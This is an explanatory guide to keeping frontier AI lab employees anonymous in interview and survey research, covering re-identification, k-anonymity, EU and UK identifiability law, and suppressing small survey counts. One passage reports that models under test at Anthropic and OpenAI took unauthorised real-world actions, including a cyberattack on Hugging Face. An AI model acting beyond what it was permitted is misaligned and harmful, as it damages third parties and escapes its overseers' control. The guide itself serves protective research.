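# Protecting the anonymity of frontier AI lab staff in interview and survey research

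## Why lab employees are hard to keep anonymous

Researchers outside frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind study how the labs handle the risks of their own technology. Much of the information they need can come only from employees, so they conduct surveys and interviews and usually promise participants anonymity. This promise is hard to keep at a frontier lab. A safety team may be so small that its members know each other's opinions and favourite phrases, and could recognise a colleague's answers without seeing a name. AI agents can now also compare a text with a large body of other writing and suggest who wrote it.

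### What researchers want to learn

Most of the questions concern conduct inside the company, such as whom engineers tell when they worry that a model is unsafe, what managers do with the warning, who hears the results when staff investigate an incident, and how many people disagree with the leadership and whether they say so. Labs publish safety policies, test results and risk reports. An outsider can learn from these which procedures a company has adopted, but can hardly tell whether staff follow them when a release date is close, or whether somebody objected and was overruled. In April 2025, for example, people inside OpenAI told journalists that the company had cut its safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. Someone with only the published test results would have had little chance of noticing this. *What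 Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports employees who raise concerns, includes the case.

The labs also study their own staff, though mostly on less sensitive subjects. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 long interviews about how AI was changing their work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared forecasts by Anthropic staff with those of the US public, and found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Employees risk little by giving a forecast, but they will answer guardedly if their employer asks whether their manager hides bad news.

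In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations that test or study AI models, were beginning assessments from within the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees. But the assessors are there with OpenAI's permission, to evaluate model alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. A researcher who wants to know how staff and management treat each other still has to ask the staff and offer them some protection for answering.

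*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, published in March 2024. Its authors spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. They quoted some lab employees' private comments without naming the speakers or their companies. One employee worried about what the report called a "lax approach to safety". Another feared that their lab could not contain a human-level AI system, which the lab thought might be near. Leaving out the company made the employees much harder to identify, but it also meant that readers could not check the complaints against any one lab's record or tell whether the two employees worked for the same lab, and no lab had to respond.

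### Anonymity, confidentiality and the anonymity set

Researchers make two different promises, and participants often confuse them. Anonymity means that nobody can tell who gave an answer, or, in a weaker version that the researcher should spell out, that nobody outside the research team can tell. Confidentiality means that the researcher knows who gave the answer and promises not to reveal it. A survey can be fully anonymous if it collects no names or technical traces such as network addresses, and if the answers themselves don't identify anyone. An interview cannot be fully anonymous, because the interviewer has met the participant or at least heard their voice, and has probably arranged the conversation by email. The Gladstone report offered confidentiality. Its interviewers knew whom they had talked to, and its readers saw anonymous excerpts.

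Two kinds of detail in an answer can reveal who gave it. A direct identifier, such as a name or an email address, identifies a person by itself, and a researcher can simply delete it. An indirect identifier, such as a team, a role or a start date, only narrows down who the person could be, but several together may point to one person. Re-identification means linking a supposedly anonymous record or quotation to a named person. It usually works through indirect identifiers, which are harder to delete because they often give an answer its meaning. For example, "The evaluation team had two days" is evidence about a lab, but it loses most of its value as evidence if "the evaluation team" is changed to "somebody".

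A quote that keeps a participant anonymous to outsiders may still identify them to colleagues, who know more. The anonymity set is the group of people who could still be the participant, given everything a particular reader knows. Suppose a lab has 40 safety staff, three of them on its smallest team, and a study quotes "a member of the safety staff". For a reader who knows only who is on each team, the anonymity set contains 40 people. If the study adds that the speaker belongs to the smallest team, the set shrinks to three. A reader on that team who did not give the interview can rule themselves out, which leaves two people. If that reader also knows that one of the two was on leave during the month of the interviews, only the speaker remains.

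### Who might identify a participant

A researcher therefore has to think about several readers, who differ in what they know and in what they can do with a name.

| Reader | What this reader knows or can obtain | What this reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including journalists | Staff profiles, papers, talks, social media posts | Publish a guess |
| Colleagues | Who works on what, who sat in which meeting, who holds which opinion | Talk, or stop trusting the participant |
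| Managers | The same, plus calendars and personnel records | Withhold projects or promotion, or dismiss |
| Company investigators | Internal messages, documents, records of who opened them | Build a case for discipline or a lawsuit |
| Litigants | Whatever a court orders the researcher or the company to hand over | Put the name into a court record |
| Anyone with an AI agent | Whatever the person who runs the agent can open | Any of the above, faster and at less cost |

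The last row overlaps with all the others. An agent can do searches that a member of the public wouldn't have the patience for, and can read everything an investigator has access to. At Anthropic, agents already work in the channels where staff talk to each other on the messaging service Slack, and by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Those agents do ordinary work, but OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT to investigate leaks. It had access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and the team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and find out which employees had had access to the information. AIWI lists that case under February 2026.

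Insiders such as colleagues, managers and company investigators are the hardest readers to defend against, mainly because the researcher does not know what they know. The researcher can estimate what a stranger could find by searching the same public pages. But nobody outside the company knows which joke a participant makes every week, or that only five people attended the meeting described in an anecdote. The participant knows some of this and can warn the researcher, but people are poor judges of their own habits of speech.

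Insiders can also act on much less certainty than an outsider would need. A journalist needs evidence to print a name, but a manager who only suspects someone can leave that person out of the next project without telling anyone why. If the suspicion is wrong, the harm falls on a colleague who never spoke to the researcher or agreed to any risk, and who may never learn what happened.

### How large the labs and their teams are

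Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. These figures come from the company's registration filing for its stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Pasricha counted 770 employees at OpenAI in 2023, when Anthropic had 300, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then, so its figure is out of date.

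Company headcounts make interviewees look harder to identify than they are. Most of those 5,300 people could not have given an interview about, say, a disputed safety test, because they work in sales, law, operations or another part of the business and were not involved. The relevant number is the size of the team, which labs seldom publish. According to AIWI, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had only two or three people in its safety organisation for most of 2025. Describing an interviewee from a team that small as "a member of xAI's safety staff" would come close to naming them.

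Fast growth protects longer-serving employees' anonymity less than one might expect. At the 2026 headcount of 5,300, a remark such as "when I joined, before 2025" places an Anthropic employee in a group of at most 940, fewer than one in five, and departures have shrunk that group further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been at the company for about nine months. This is one outsider's estimate, but if it is about right, anyone who can describe how the lab handled something two years ago belongs to a small minority, and those are the people a historian of safety decisions most wants to interview.

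Labs also close teams. In February 2026 OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, whose job was to help ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Nobody new can join a closed team, so its former members are a fixed group that any colleague from the period can name.

### What participants stand to lose

An employee who is identified could lose their job and, with it, their unvested equity, which is the shares or options that the company has promised but that they have yet to earn by staying. This equity can be a large part of a person's pay at the labs. Anthropic's spending on stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, which the company attributed to its growing headcount, EconoTimes reported. Because the median tenure is a matter of months, many employees probably haven't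 yet earned most of their equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI showed that vested equity, which an employee has already earned, could be at risk too. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth at the time, according to AIWI. AIWI also cites a post on the web forum LessWrong for the claim that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later retreated from the policy. Kokotajlo chose to act under his own name and knew what he could lose, whereas a participant whom an insider identifies after publication never chose to take that risk.

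The dispute contributed to a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, about half of them anonymously. They asked the companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. The anonymous signatures are some evidence that those signers expected retaliation, but not of how likely it was.

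Damage to reputation and influence is harder to value in money. Frontier AI is a small field in which the same few companies hire the same people, so a reputation for disloyalty can follow someone from one lab to the next. Gladstone's chief executive told Perrigo that many of the employees who confided in Gladstone expected to lose their say in later decisions if they blew the whistle in public. No law on dismissal would restore that influence, and losing it matters most to people who stay at a lab because they hope to make it safer. Statutes such as California's SB-53 now protect some whistleblowers at AI companies, but they may not cover the many participants in a study of workplace culture who are not reporting wrongdoing.

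### Staff who speak under their own names

Many employees now voice their concerns openly. Axios reported that in February 2026 an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns and another OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, wrote publicly of finally feeling "the existential threat that AI is posing". In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. On 7 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a long public post that accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. More unusually, two people who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of the post, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills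 all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

AIWI, however, found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people raised concerns anonymously through journalists, and concluded that anonymous reporting was far outpacing public disclosure. The count covers only cases that reached the press and that AIWI chose to include, so it cannot establish whether anonymous or public speech is more common. Hubinger and Marks wrote publicly about how dangerous the technology is and how far the field is from controlling it, while the anonymous cases concern particular acts, such as a shortened test, a government contract or a report that a company never filed. Hubinger and Marks also lead teams, and a junior colleague cannot assume that the company would tolerate the same openness from them.

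Researchers need to ask each participant which protection they want, since some would rather be named for the credit and influence it brings. When an unnamed critic appears in a study, colleagues will first suspect employees who have criticised their lab in public, whether or not those employees took part.

### The labs' reasons for secrecy

Labs have legitimate reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. Their training methods are trade secrets valuable to competitors, and a thief who copied a finished model would have the product of that work. According to the Gladstone report, as quoted by Perrigo, many technical staff privately judged that their labs' security could not withstand a sustained campaign by a skilled attacker. A detailed public account of the weak points would help that attacker. Nolan reported that in 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing took unauthorised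 actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A full technical description of such an attack could help others repeat it. The "Right to Warn" signers accepted part of this argument, since they asked for protection for going public only where other routes had failed.

Little of what a researcher needs to study safety culture is secret in this sense. A participant can explain who learned of an incident, how long managers took to respond and whether anyone objected, without describing how the model got through the defences. A researcher who says at the start of an interview that they do not want to hear technical secrets protects both the lab and the participant. This protection is incomplete, because an investigator looking for a stolen training method will search messages and calendars, and may find that a participant arranged an interview about something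 else.

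## How ordinary details combine to single out one person

Every indirect identifier in a study shrinks the anonymity set, the group of people who could still be the participant. Before publication, a researcher with some knowledge of who works at the lab can use simple arithmetic to estimate how small the set will become.

### Each detail as a filter

Suppose a lab has 40 safety staff, and a study quotes one of them and mentions in passing that this person joined within the past year, came from a university and works in London. At this lab, 40% of the safety staff joined within the past year, 30% came from a university and 50% work in London. If the three details are independent, meaning that people who fit one are no more or less likely to fit the others, then about 40 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.4 people fit the whole description.

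| Published detail | Share of staff who fit | People left | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the safety staff | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| Joined within the past year | 40% | 16 | 1.32 |
| Came from a university | 30% | 4.8 | 1.74 |
| Works in London | 50% | 2.4 | 1.00 |

The 2.4 is an average. The actual number of people in a lab who fit the description is a whole number, and it is at least one because the participant fits. Allowing for this, the participant shares the description with about two colleagues on average, but in roughly one in ten labs with these proportions, nobody else fits it.

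The last column shows the same calculation in bits, a unit of information. Each bit halves the group, so picking one person out of 40 takes log2 40, or 5.3 bits. A detail that fits a share *p* of the group supplies log2(1/*p*) bits. The three details supply 4.1 bits, which leaves the reader 1.3 bits short, equivalent to the same remaining group of 2.4 people. One more detail that fits about four in ten of the staff would make up the difference.

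Because bits add, a researcher can keep a running total for each participant while drafting and see how close it is to 5.3. The total also shows that the answer to a question can expose some people more than others. Naming the largest team gives 1.2 bits about one of its members, while naming the smallest gives 3.7. The researcher can then add several more details about a member of the largest team before the total reaches 5.3, but hardly any about a member of the smallest.

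### When details depend on each other

Real details are rarely independent, so multiplication can overestimate or underestimate how many people fit them. In the example lab, 16 people joined within the past year and 12 came from a university, so multiplication predicts that about five people did both. But if the lab has lately hired mostly from universities, all 12 may be among the newcomers. In that case, 12 people fit the two details, and if half of them work in London, six fit all three. The participant is then harder to identify than multiplication suggests. A researcher who relies on it may cut a detail unnecessarily, which loses evidence but harms nobody.

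Multiplication is dangerous when details rarely go together, because it overestimates how many people fit both. Suppose the study mentions that the speaker joined within the past year and holds a senior post, and that 12 of the 40 staff are senior. Multiplication again predicts that about five people fit both details. But most people reach a senior post after some years at a company, so the lab may have only one senior newcomer. The two details would then identify the participant, even though each fits at least a dozen people.

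Interview studies are prone to this second kind of error because people with unusual careers often have the most interesting things to say. An engineer who moved from product to safety can compare the two cultures, and a researcher will want to quote the comparison and explain why the speaker can make it. Where possible, the researcher should count the people who fit a combination instead of multiplying shares. Participants often know how many of their colleagues are both new and senior, so the researcher can ask them.

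### k-anonymity

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney developed the standard way to specify how many people a published combination of details should fit. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a published table as k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it occurs in at least *k* records. Sweeney calls such a set of indirect identifiers a "quasi-identifier". With *k* = 5, somebody who knows a person's birth year, sex and district will find at least five records that could be that person's. The publisher achieves this by making details coarser, such as giving a birth year instead of a full birth date, or by leaving some out.

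In an interview study, it is natural to define *k* by counting staff, so that every published description fits at least *k* of them. If a study of the example lab names each speaker's team, *k* is 3, because the smallest team has 3 members. If it describes the teams of 7 and 3 as one group, *k* rises to 10. Counting all staff is looser than Sweeney's definition, which counts only records in the published table, and it is safe only while readers do not know which staff took part.

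A large *k* does not help if everyone in the group gave the same answer. In the invented patient table that Sweeney uses to illustrate the rule, *k* is 2 and both black women born in 1965 have high blood pressure. Anyone who knows that such a woman is in the table learns her condition without working out which record is hers. Tables of counts from small teams have the same problem.

### The governor's medical record

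Sweeney's paper also describes the case that made the problem famous. In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts, held nearly a hundred items of data on each medical visit by about 135,000 employees and their relatives. Believing the data to be anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records still contained each patient's postal code, birth date and sex. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of the city of Cambridge, which listed the same three details with names and addresses. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of those were men, and only Weld lived in his postal district. Sweeney estimated that these three details were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population.

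The demonstration influenced US rules on health privacy, but Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argued that it was far from typical. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, some of the tests he had and the diagnosis. Anyone who had followed the news could have recognised his record without the voter list. The list covered only about 55% of the city's population, so an unregistered man might have shared Weld's birth date and postal district. Barth-Jones calculated that without the news reports, the match would have had a 62% to 66% chance of being right.

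Barth-Jones concluded from this that, in general, a reader can be certain of a match only with a complete and accurate list of everyone who could be the person in the record, and that outsiders rarely have one. In a 2011 US government test, statisticians tried to re-identify about 15,000 hospital patients from records that complied with the newer rules, and succeeded with two.

This should be more reassuring to a hospital than to someone who studies AI labs. The voter roll was incomplete, but a safety team's members know everyone on the team. Barth-Jones accepts that people could probably compile near-perfect lists of small populations from personal knowledge. Colleagues have also seen for themselves who argued with whom and who stayed late before a launch, and this knowledge can serve the same purpose as the news reports about Weld. Any unique combination of details can identify someone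 if it appears both in an anonymous record and next to a name, even without birth dates and postal codes, as Sweeney explained to Health Data Management in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*.

### Counting against what a colleague knows

Sweeney's method depends on the publisher knowing which details a reader could match with other information, and Sweeney concedes that publishers cannot always know this. In a study of lab staff they usually don't, so a value of *k* calculated from public information may be far too high.

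Suppose that the 12-person team at the example lab evaluates models, and that a study contains this passage: "A member of the evaluation team described a meeting in March at which a manager halved the time for testing. The same thing had happened, this person said, when they worked on the previous launch." The interviews took place in June, according to the methods section. A member of the public can use only the team to narrow down who spoke, but a colleague on the team can also use the March meeting, the previous launch and the interview date.

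| What the reader takes into account | People left for the public | People left for a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker belongs to the evaluation team | 12 | 12 |
| Who attended the March meeting | 12 | 6 |
| Who worked on the previous launch | 12 | 3 |
| Who was on leave throughout June | 12 | 2 |
| The colleague did not give the interview | 12 | 1 |

The passage therefore has a *k* of 12 for the public and 1 for the colleague. No single fact in the table would have been enough to identify the person. The researcher chose to print the meeting and the launch, but probably considered the month a routine methodological detail, and could not have known who was on leave.

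A colleague who saw the participant having coffee with the researcher, or who noticed the researcher's name in a shared calendar, doesn't need to combine details to identify a likely participant. They only need to check whether the published description fits the person they already suspect. Where and how the researcher arranges an interview can therefore affect anonymity as much as what they publish.

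The researcher should work out *k* for the best-informed reader they can imagine. The participant is the best person to ask, for example about who else was in the room, who has heard them tell the story before, and who knows about the interview. If the study had left out the meeting and the earlier launch, the colleague would have had ten candidates, assuming that only one person on the team was away in June. But readers would also have lost the evidence that managers had cut testing time twice, which is the sort of pattern that safety culture research is meant to find. Researchers can sometimes reword an account to keep the pattern and leave out the meeting.

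### Participant numbers

Many interview studies label each quotation with a participant number, such as "P7", to show readers that the evidence does not all come from one person. If the number stays the same throughout, readers can also collect everything P7 said. Suppose one quotation shows that P7 joined within the past year, another that P7 came from a university, and a third that P7 works in London. At the example lab, these details fit 16, 12 and 20 people separately but only 2.4 together, as in the filter calculation. A researcher who checked each quotation on its own would have found nothing wrong.

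Sweeney described the same weakness in tables. Two tables drawn from the same records can each satisfy k-anonymity, but if they share a column such as the patient's complaint, a reader can use it to join them, and some of the joined records will be unique. Sweeney proposed treating everything already published as known to the reader and basing any later table on the earlier one. Similarly, a second paper about the same interview participants should not describe them in new ways. If the first paper calls P7 "a senior researcher" and the second calls P7 "a London employee", readers of both will know that P7 is a senior researcher in London.

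Participant numbers can also help identify people, because researchers often assign them in interview order. A colleague who knows who spoke to the researcher first can guess who P1 is, and then attribute everything else P1 said to that person. Sweeney showed a similar risk with tables, which readers could match line by line if the publisher left the rows in the same order, and recommended shuffling the rows.

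One alternative is to give each quotation its own label, or none. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, did something similar when it consulted the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, and its system attached a random 33-digit code to each comment. Because the codes were assigned to comments rather than people, the consultants who later assessed some of the comments could not use them to tell which comments came from the same person.

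If each quotation has a separate label, readers can no longer tell whether ten quotations come from ten people. The researcher can partly make up for this by stating how many participants the study quotes and the largest number of quotations from any one of them. Readers still cannot check whether a participant contradicted themselves, or whether the people who complained about managers also complained about deadlines. A compromise is to keep participant numbers the same within a chapter and change them between chapters. Neither method helps if a participant has a distinctive way of speaking, because a reader or a program that compares writing style can link the quotations by their wording.

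### Referrals

Researchers often find participants in closed organisations by asking each one to suggest others. This works because an employee who would ignore a stranger's email may trust a friend's recommendation. But participants also learn who else probably took part. Someone who was referred by one colleague and then suggested three more may know who four of the other participants are.

Knowing who took part in a study leaves a reader with fewer people to consider. Suppose researchers interview eight of the 40 safety staff and describe one of them in a way that fits 12 of the 40. A reader who doesn't know who took part has 12 candidates, but one who knows all eight participants can narrow this to about three on average, including the person described. Few people will know all eight, but a handful of participants could come close by sharing what they know about who took part.

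The researcher can ask participants to forward an open invitation to a wide group, with an address for replies, so that the person who forwards it does not learn who answered. This will probably bring fewer replies, because an invitation to thirty people carries less weight than a word from one friend. Starting from several unconnected people also helps, because no participant then knows about more than one chain of referrals. Using several starting points may also improve the evidence, since people tend to recommend friends who think as they do. Whichever method the researcher uses, they should never confirm to one participant that another took part.

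### Legal tests for identifiability

Much the same question arises in data protection law, which applies only to information about identifiable people. A researcher in the EU or the UK who publishes such information has duties towards the people it concerns and may have to pay damages. The central test is in Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the UK has kept in its own version. Whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the holder of the data or anyone else, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

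The CJEU ruled in 2024 that whether a person is identifiable depends partly on what readers already know. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, had published a press release accusing an unnamed Greek scientist of research fraud. It gave her sex and nationality, described her as young, and mentioned the size of her grant and her father's job at the same university. A lower court dismissed her claim for damages, reasoning that an average reader could not have identified her from the press release alone. A journalist had named her, but the lower court disregarded this because he was a specialist with outside knowledge of her. The CJEU rejected that reasoning in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*. It held that people in her field who knew her career could combine the details without disproportionate effort, and that she did not have to prove that any of them had done so.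 Strangers could also have identified her by looking through the 70 or so Greek projects on the funder's website.

The lower court then ordered the European Commission to pay the scientist €50,000. It found that the public had needed only one of the personal details, the amount of the grant, as Wahl (2025) reports in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*. Greek courts have since cleared her of all the charges. In a lab study, describing a participant as a "member of the evaluation team" is closely comparable to describing her as a "Greek scientist" in this case. The researcher should count colleagues among the readers who might identify a participant, and should be able to explain why readers need each indirect identifier.

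The SRB's case led to a further ruling in September 2025, usually called *EDPS v SRB* after the EU's data protection supervisor, who brought the appeal. The SRB had passed 1,104 of the comments to the firm Deloitte and kept the key that linked codes to names. The CJEU held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it, so the comments were information about the people who wrote them. Whether those people were identifiable depended on who held the comments. They were identifiable to the SRB, which had the key, but perhaps not to Deloitte, provided it could not identify them by other means, such as cross-checking. The SRB should have told commenters at the start that their comments might go to Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

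The CJEU ruling is directly relevant to interview research because interview answers are largely opinions. A transcript without names remains personal data for a researcher who knows who gave the interview. A quotation that is anonymous to a stranger may also be personal data for a colleague who can identify the speaker. The CJEU added that when a holder passes data to people who can reasonably identify someone, the data count as personal for that transfer. Publishing a quotation passes it to everyone, including such colleagues. A researcher who plans to send recordings to a transcription company should tell participants before they agree to take part.

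The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines in July 2026 that build on these rulings. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, the EDPB would presume data anonymous if they meet three conditions: no record contains a unique combination of details, nobody can link a record to one about the same person elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference that affects an individual. Data that fail a condition need closer analysis, and a long interview transcript will nearly always fail the first. The EDPB also warns publishers not to assume that readers lack a motive to re-identify people. It expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, so data that are anonymous now may not remain anonymous.

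The European Commission has proposed a narrower definition of personal data. Under the wording in IAPP's *Leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition of personal data*, information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. This could exempt a researcher from GDPR duties for an anonymous survey whose respondents only their colleagues could recognise. A compromise text that circulated among the member states in May 2026 dropped the change, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

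The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects publishers to imagine a "motivated intruder". The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes someone reasonably competent who has access to the internet, public records and AI chatbots, and who will question people who may know more. The intruder may also have prior knowledge, like the employee in one ICO example who realises that an absence statistic refers to a colleague on long-term sick leave. The ICO tells publishers to repeat their assessment from time to time because new information may appear. If a participant leaves the lab and repeats an anecdote from the study in a public resignation post, anyone who reads both can identify them, and the researcher cannot take the study back.

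The ICO does not, however, count an educated guess as identification, even if the guess is right. A reader must have a degree of certainty that the information is about one person and not another. That limit is workable for a regulator, but it leaves lab staff exposed to managers who act on suspicion. UK law also does not set a safe value of *k*. *The Data Brief*, published by the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, notes in discussing the *Spivack* case that no fixed rule requires publishers to withhold small datasets. Researchers have to choose *k* themselves, and at a lab they should base it on how little certainty a manager needs before acting.

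## Publishing survey counts from small teams

Even when a researcher publishes only totals from a survey of a lab's staff, readers can often work out individual answers from small teams by subtracting one published figure from another. Government statisticians face the same problem when they publish a census. They have developed methods, known as statistical disclosure control, for changing or withholding figures to avoid revealing information about individuals.

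Suppose a researcher asks all 40 safety staff at the example lab whether they have held back a safety concern in the past year, and everyone answers.

| Team | Held back a concern | Did not | Share who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 18 | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| Team of 12 | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Team of 7 | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Team of 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| All 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |

If the researcher publishes this table, managers will learn that every member of the smallest team kept quiet about something.

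### Thresholds

The simplest protection is a threshold, the minimum number of people a published figure must be based on. Statisticians call an entry below the threshold a small cell. Some US agencies require at least 3 respondents and others 5, according to *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a primer by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. The UK's secure research service checks results against a default threshold of 10, according to the Department for Education's *DfE ONS statistical disclosure control policy*.

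The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), the UK government's guidance, treats counts of 3 or more as safe in most surveys. A count of 1 isolates somebody, and in a count of 2 each person may be able to identify the other. The threshold of 3 assumes that a respondent can recognise at most one other. The guidance warns that this assumption may fail when a survey covers whole groups, such as pupils who filled in the questionnaire in the same room. A safety team is a group of this kind. The guidance also tells statisticians to protect a survey like a census if it reaches a large share of a group, because readers can then assume that any given member took part.

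A threshold of 3 people per team would not protect anyone in the example lab's smallest team, which has three members who all said yes. A threshold of 5 would hide that team, and a threshold of 10 would also hide the team of 7. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* tested different thresholds on real and synthetic data and found that no number is provably best. Higher thresholds sometimes increased the risk of disclosure, and clearer guidance on what to publish could reduce it more effectively.

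### Hiding figures and checking that they stay hidden

Removing a small cell from a table is called primary suppression, and it often fails by itself. If the researcher removes only the smallest team's figure, a reader can recover it by subtracting the other three teams' figures from the total (16 − 13 = 3). The researcher therefore has to remove at least one more figure, which is called complementary or secondary suppression.

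Also hiding the team of 7, the obvious choice because it is the next smallest, would still reveal that most of its members held back a concern. The published teams account for 9 of the 16 people who held back a concern, so the two hidden teams account for 7. The smallest team has only 3 members, so at least 4 of those 7 people must be in the other hidden team.

The researcher can calculate such bounds before publishing. Let *R* be the number of yes answers across the hidden teams, which is the total minus the published figures. For a hidden team of *n* people, let *m* be the number of people in the other hidden teams. The team's lowest possible count is *R* − *m*, or zero if that is negative, and its highest is the smaller of *n* and *R*. For the team of 7, *R* is 7 and *m* is 3, which gives a range of 4 to 7. The next table shows what a reader could infer from four versions, each including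 the total of 16.

| Teams whose figures appear | Team of 12 | Team of 7 | Team of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 12 and 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 18 and 12 | 3 | 4 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| 18 and 7 | 3 to 6 | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| 18 only | 0 to 10 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 3 |

The calculation has to include team sizes even if the published table leaves them out, because colleagues know them. Without the sizes, the team of 7 would appear to have a safe range of 0 to 7.

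The researcher should also repeat the calculation for readers who know some of the answers, as every respondent does. Suppose the table hides the two smallest teams, and the three people on the team of 7 who answered no share their answers with each other. They know that at most 4 of their team said yes, and the table shows that at least 4 did. They can conclude that the other four people on their team and everyone on the smallest team held back a concern. If the table hid the teams of 12 and 3 instead, nine people would have to share their answers to learn as much about the smallest team. That version suits a threshold of 5. With a threshold of 10, the team of 7 also needs protection, and only the last version protects it.

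Merging categories is often simpler than hiding figures. The researcher could report that 7 of the 10 people in the two smallest teams held back a concern. This gives readers the same information as leaving two gaps, because they could have calculated the 7 themselves, but it looks more open. It is safer to combine all the teams except the largest and report 10 of 22.

That merger removes much of the finding. Before it, the table showed that 30% of staff in the two larger teams held back a concern, compared with 70% in the two smaller ones, which might suggest that people in small teams find it harder to speak up. The merged table shows 33% and 45%. The Government Analysis Function advises statisticians to consider withholding a table if they would have to suppress more than 60% of it. Hiding three of the four teams would exceed that threshold, so the researcher might do better to publish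 only the total.

US agencies sometimes ask respondents for written permission to publish a sensitive figure. The Federal Committee describes this practice for business data and considers it most useful in small surveys. In a lab, all three members of the smallest team would have to agree. The others might pressure anyone who refused, and all three would learn from the request that their team's result was unusual.

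Tables with both rows and columns are much harder to check by hand. The Federal Committee gives an invented example that counts delinquent children in four counties by the education of the head of their household. The first version hides nine of the 16 figures that are not totals, with at least two hidden in every affected row and column. A reader can still add two row totals and subtract two column totals, which cancels every unknown except one and shows that its value is 1. Hiding a different set of nine figures prevents this.

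Statisticians check such tables by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values an unknown can take under a set of equations and limits. Statistics Denmark's *SDC Tabular data, methods*, a set of training slides, applies it to a table of turnover with four hidden figures and shows that one of them must lie between €5 million and €30 million. The researcher then decides whether that range is wide enough. Programs such as Tau-Argus can choose which figures to hide, but for a single column of teams the formula for *R* and *m* is enough.

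### Rounding

Rounding keeps a figure in every cell and makes each one less exact. In small teams it can fail in unexpected ways.

| Version | Team of 18 | Team of 12 | Team of 7 | Team of 3 | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Nearest 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Nearest 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Controlled rounding to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

When a researcher rounds counts to the nearest 5, a published 5 could mean any count from 3 to 7. A team of three cannot have a count above 3, so the reader knows the count is exactly 3. Rounding to the nearest 10 protects that team, since a published 0 could mean anything from 0 to 3, but makes the table almost useless.

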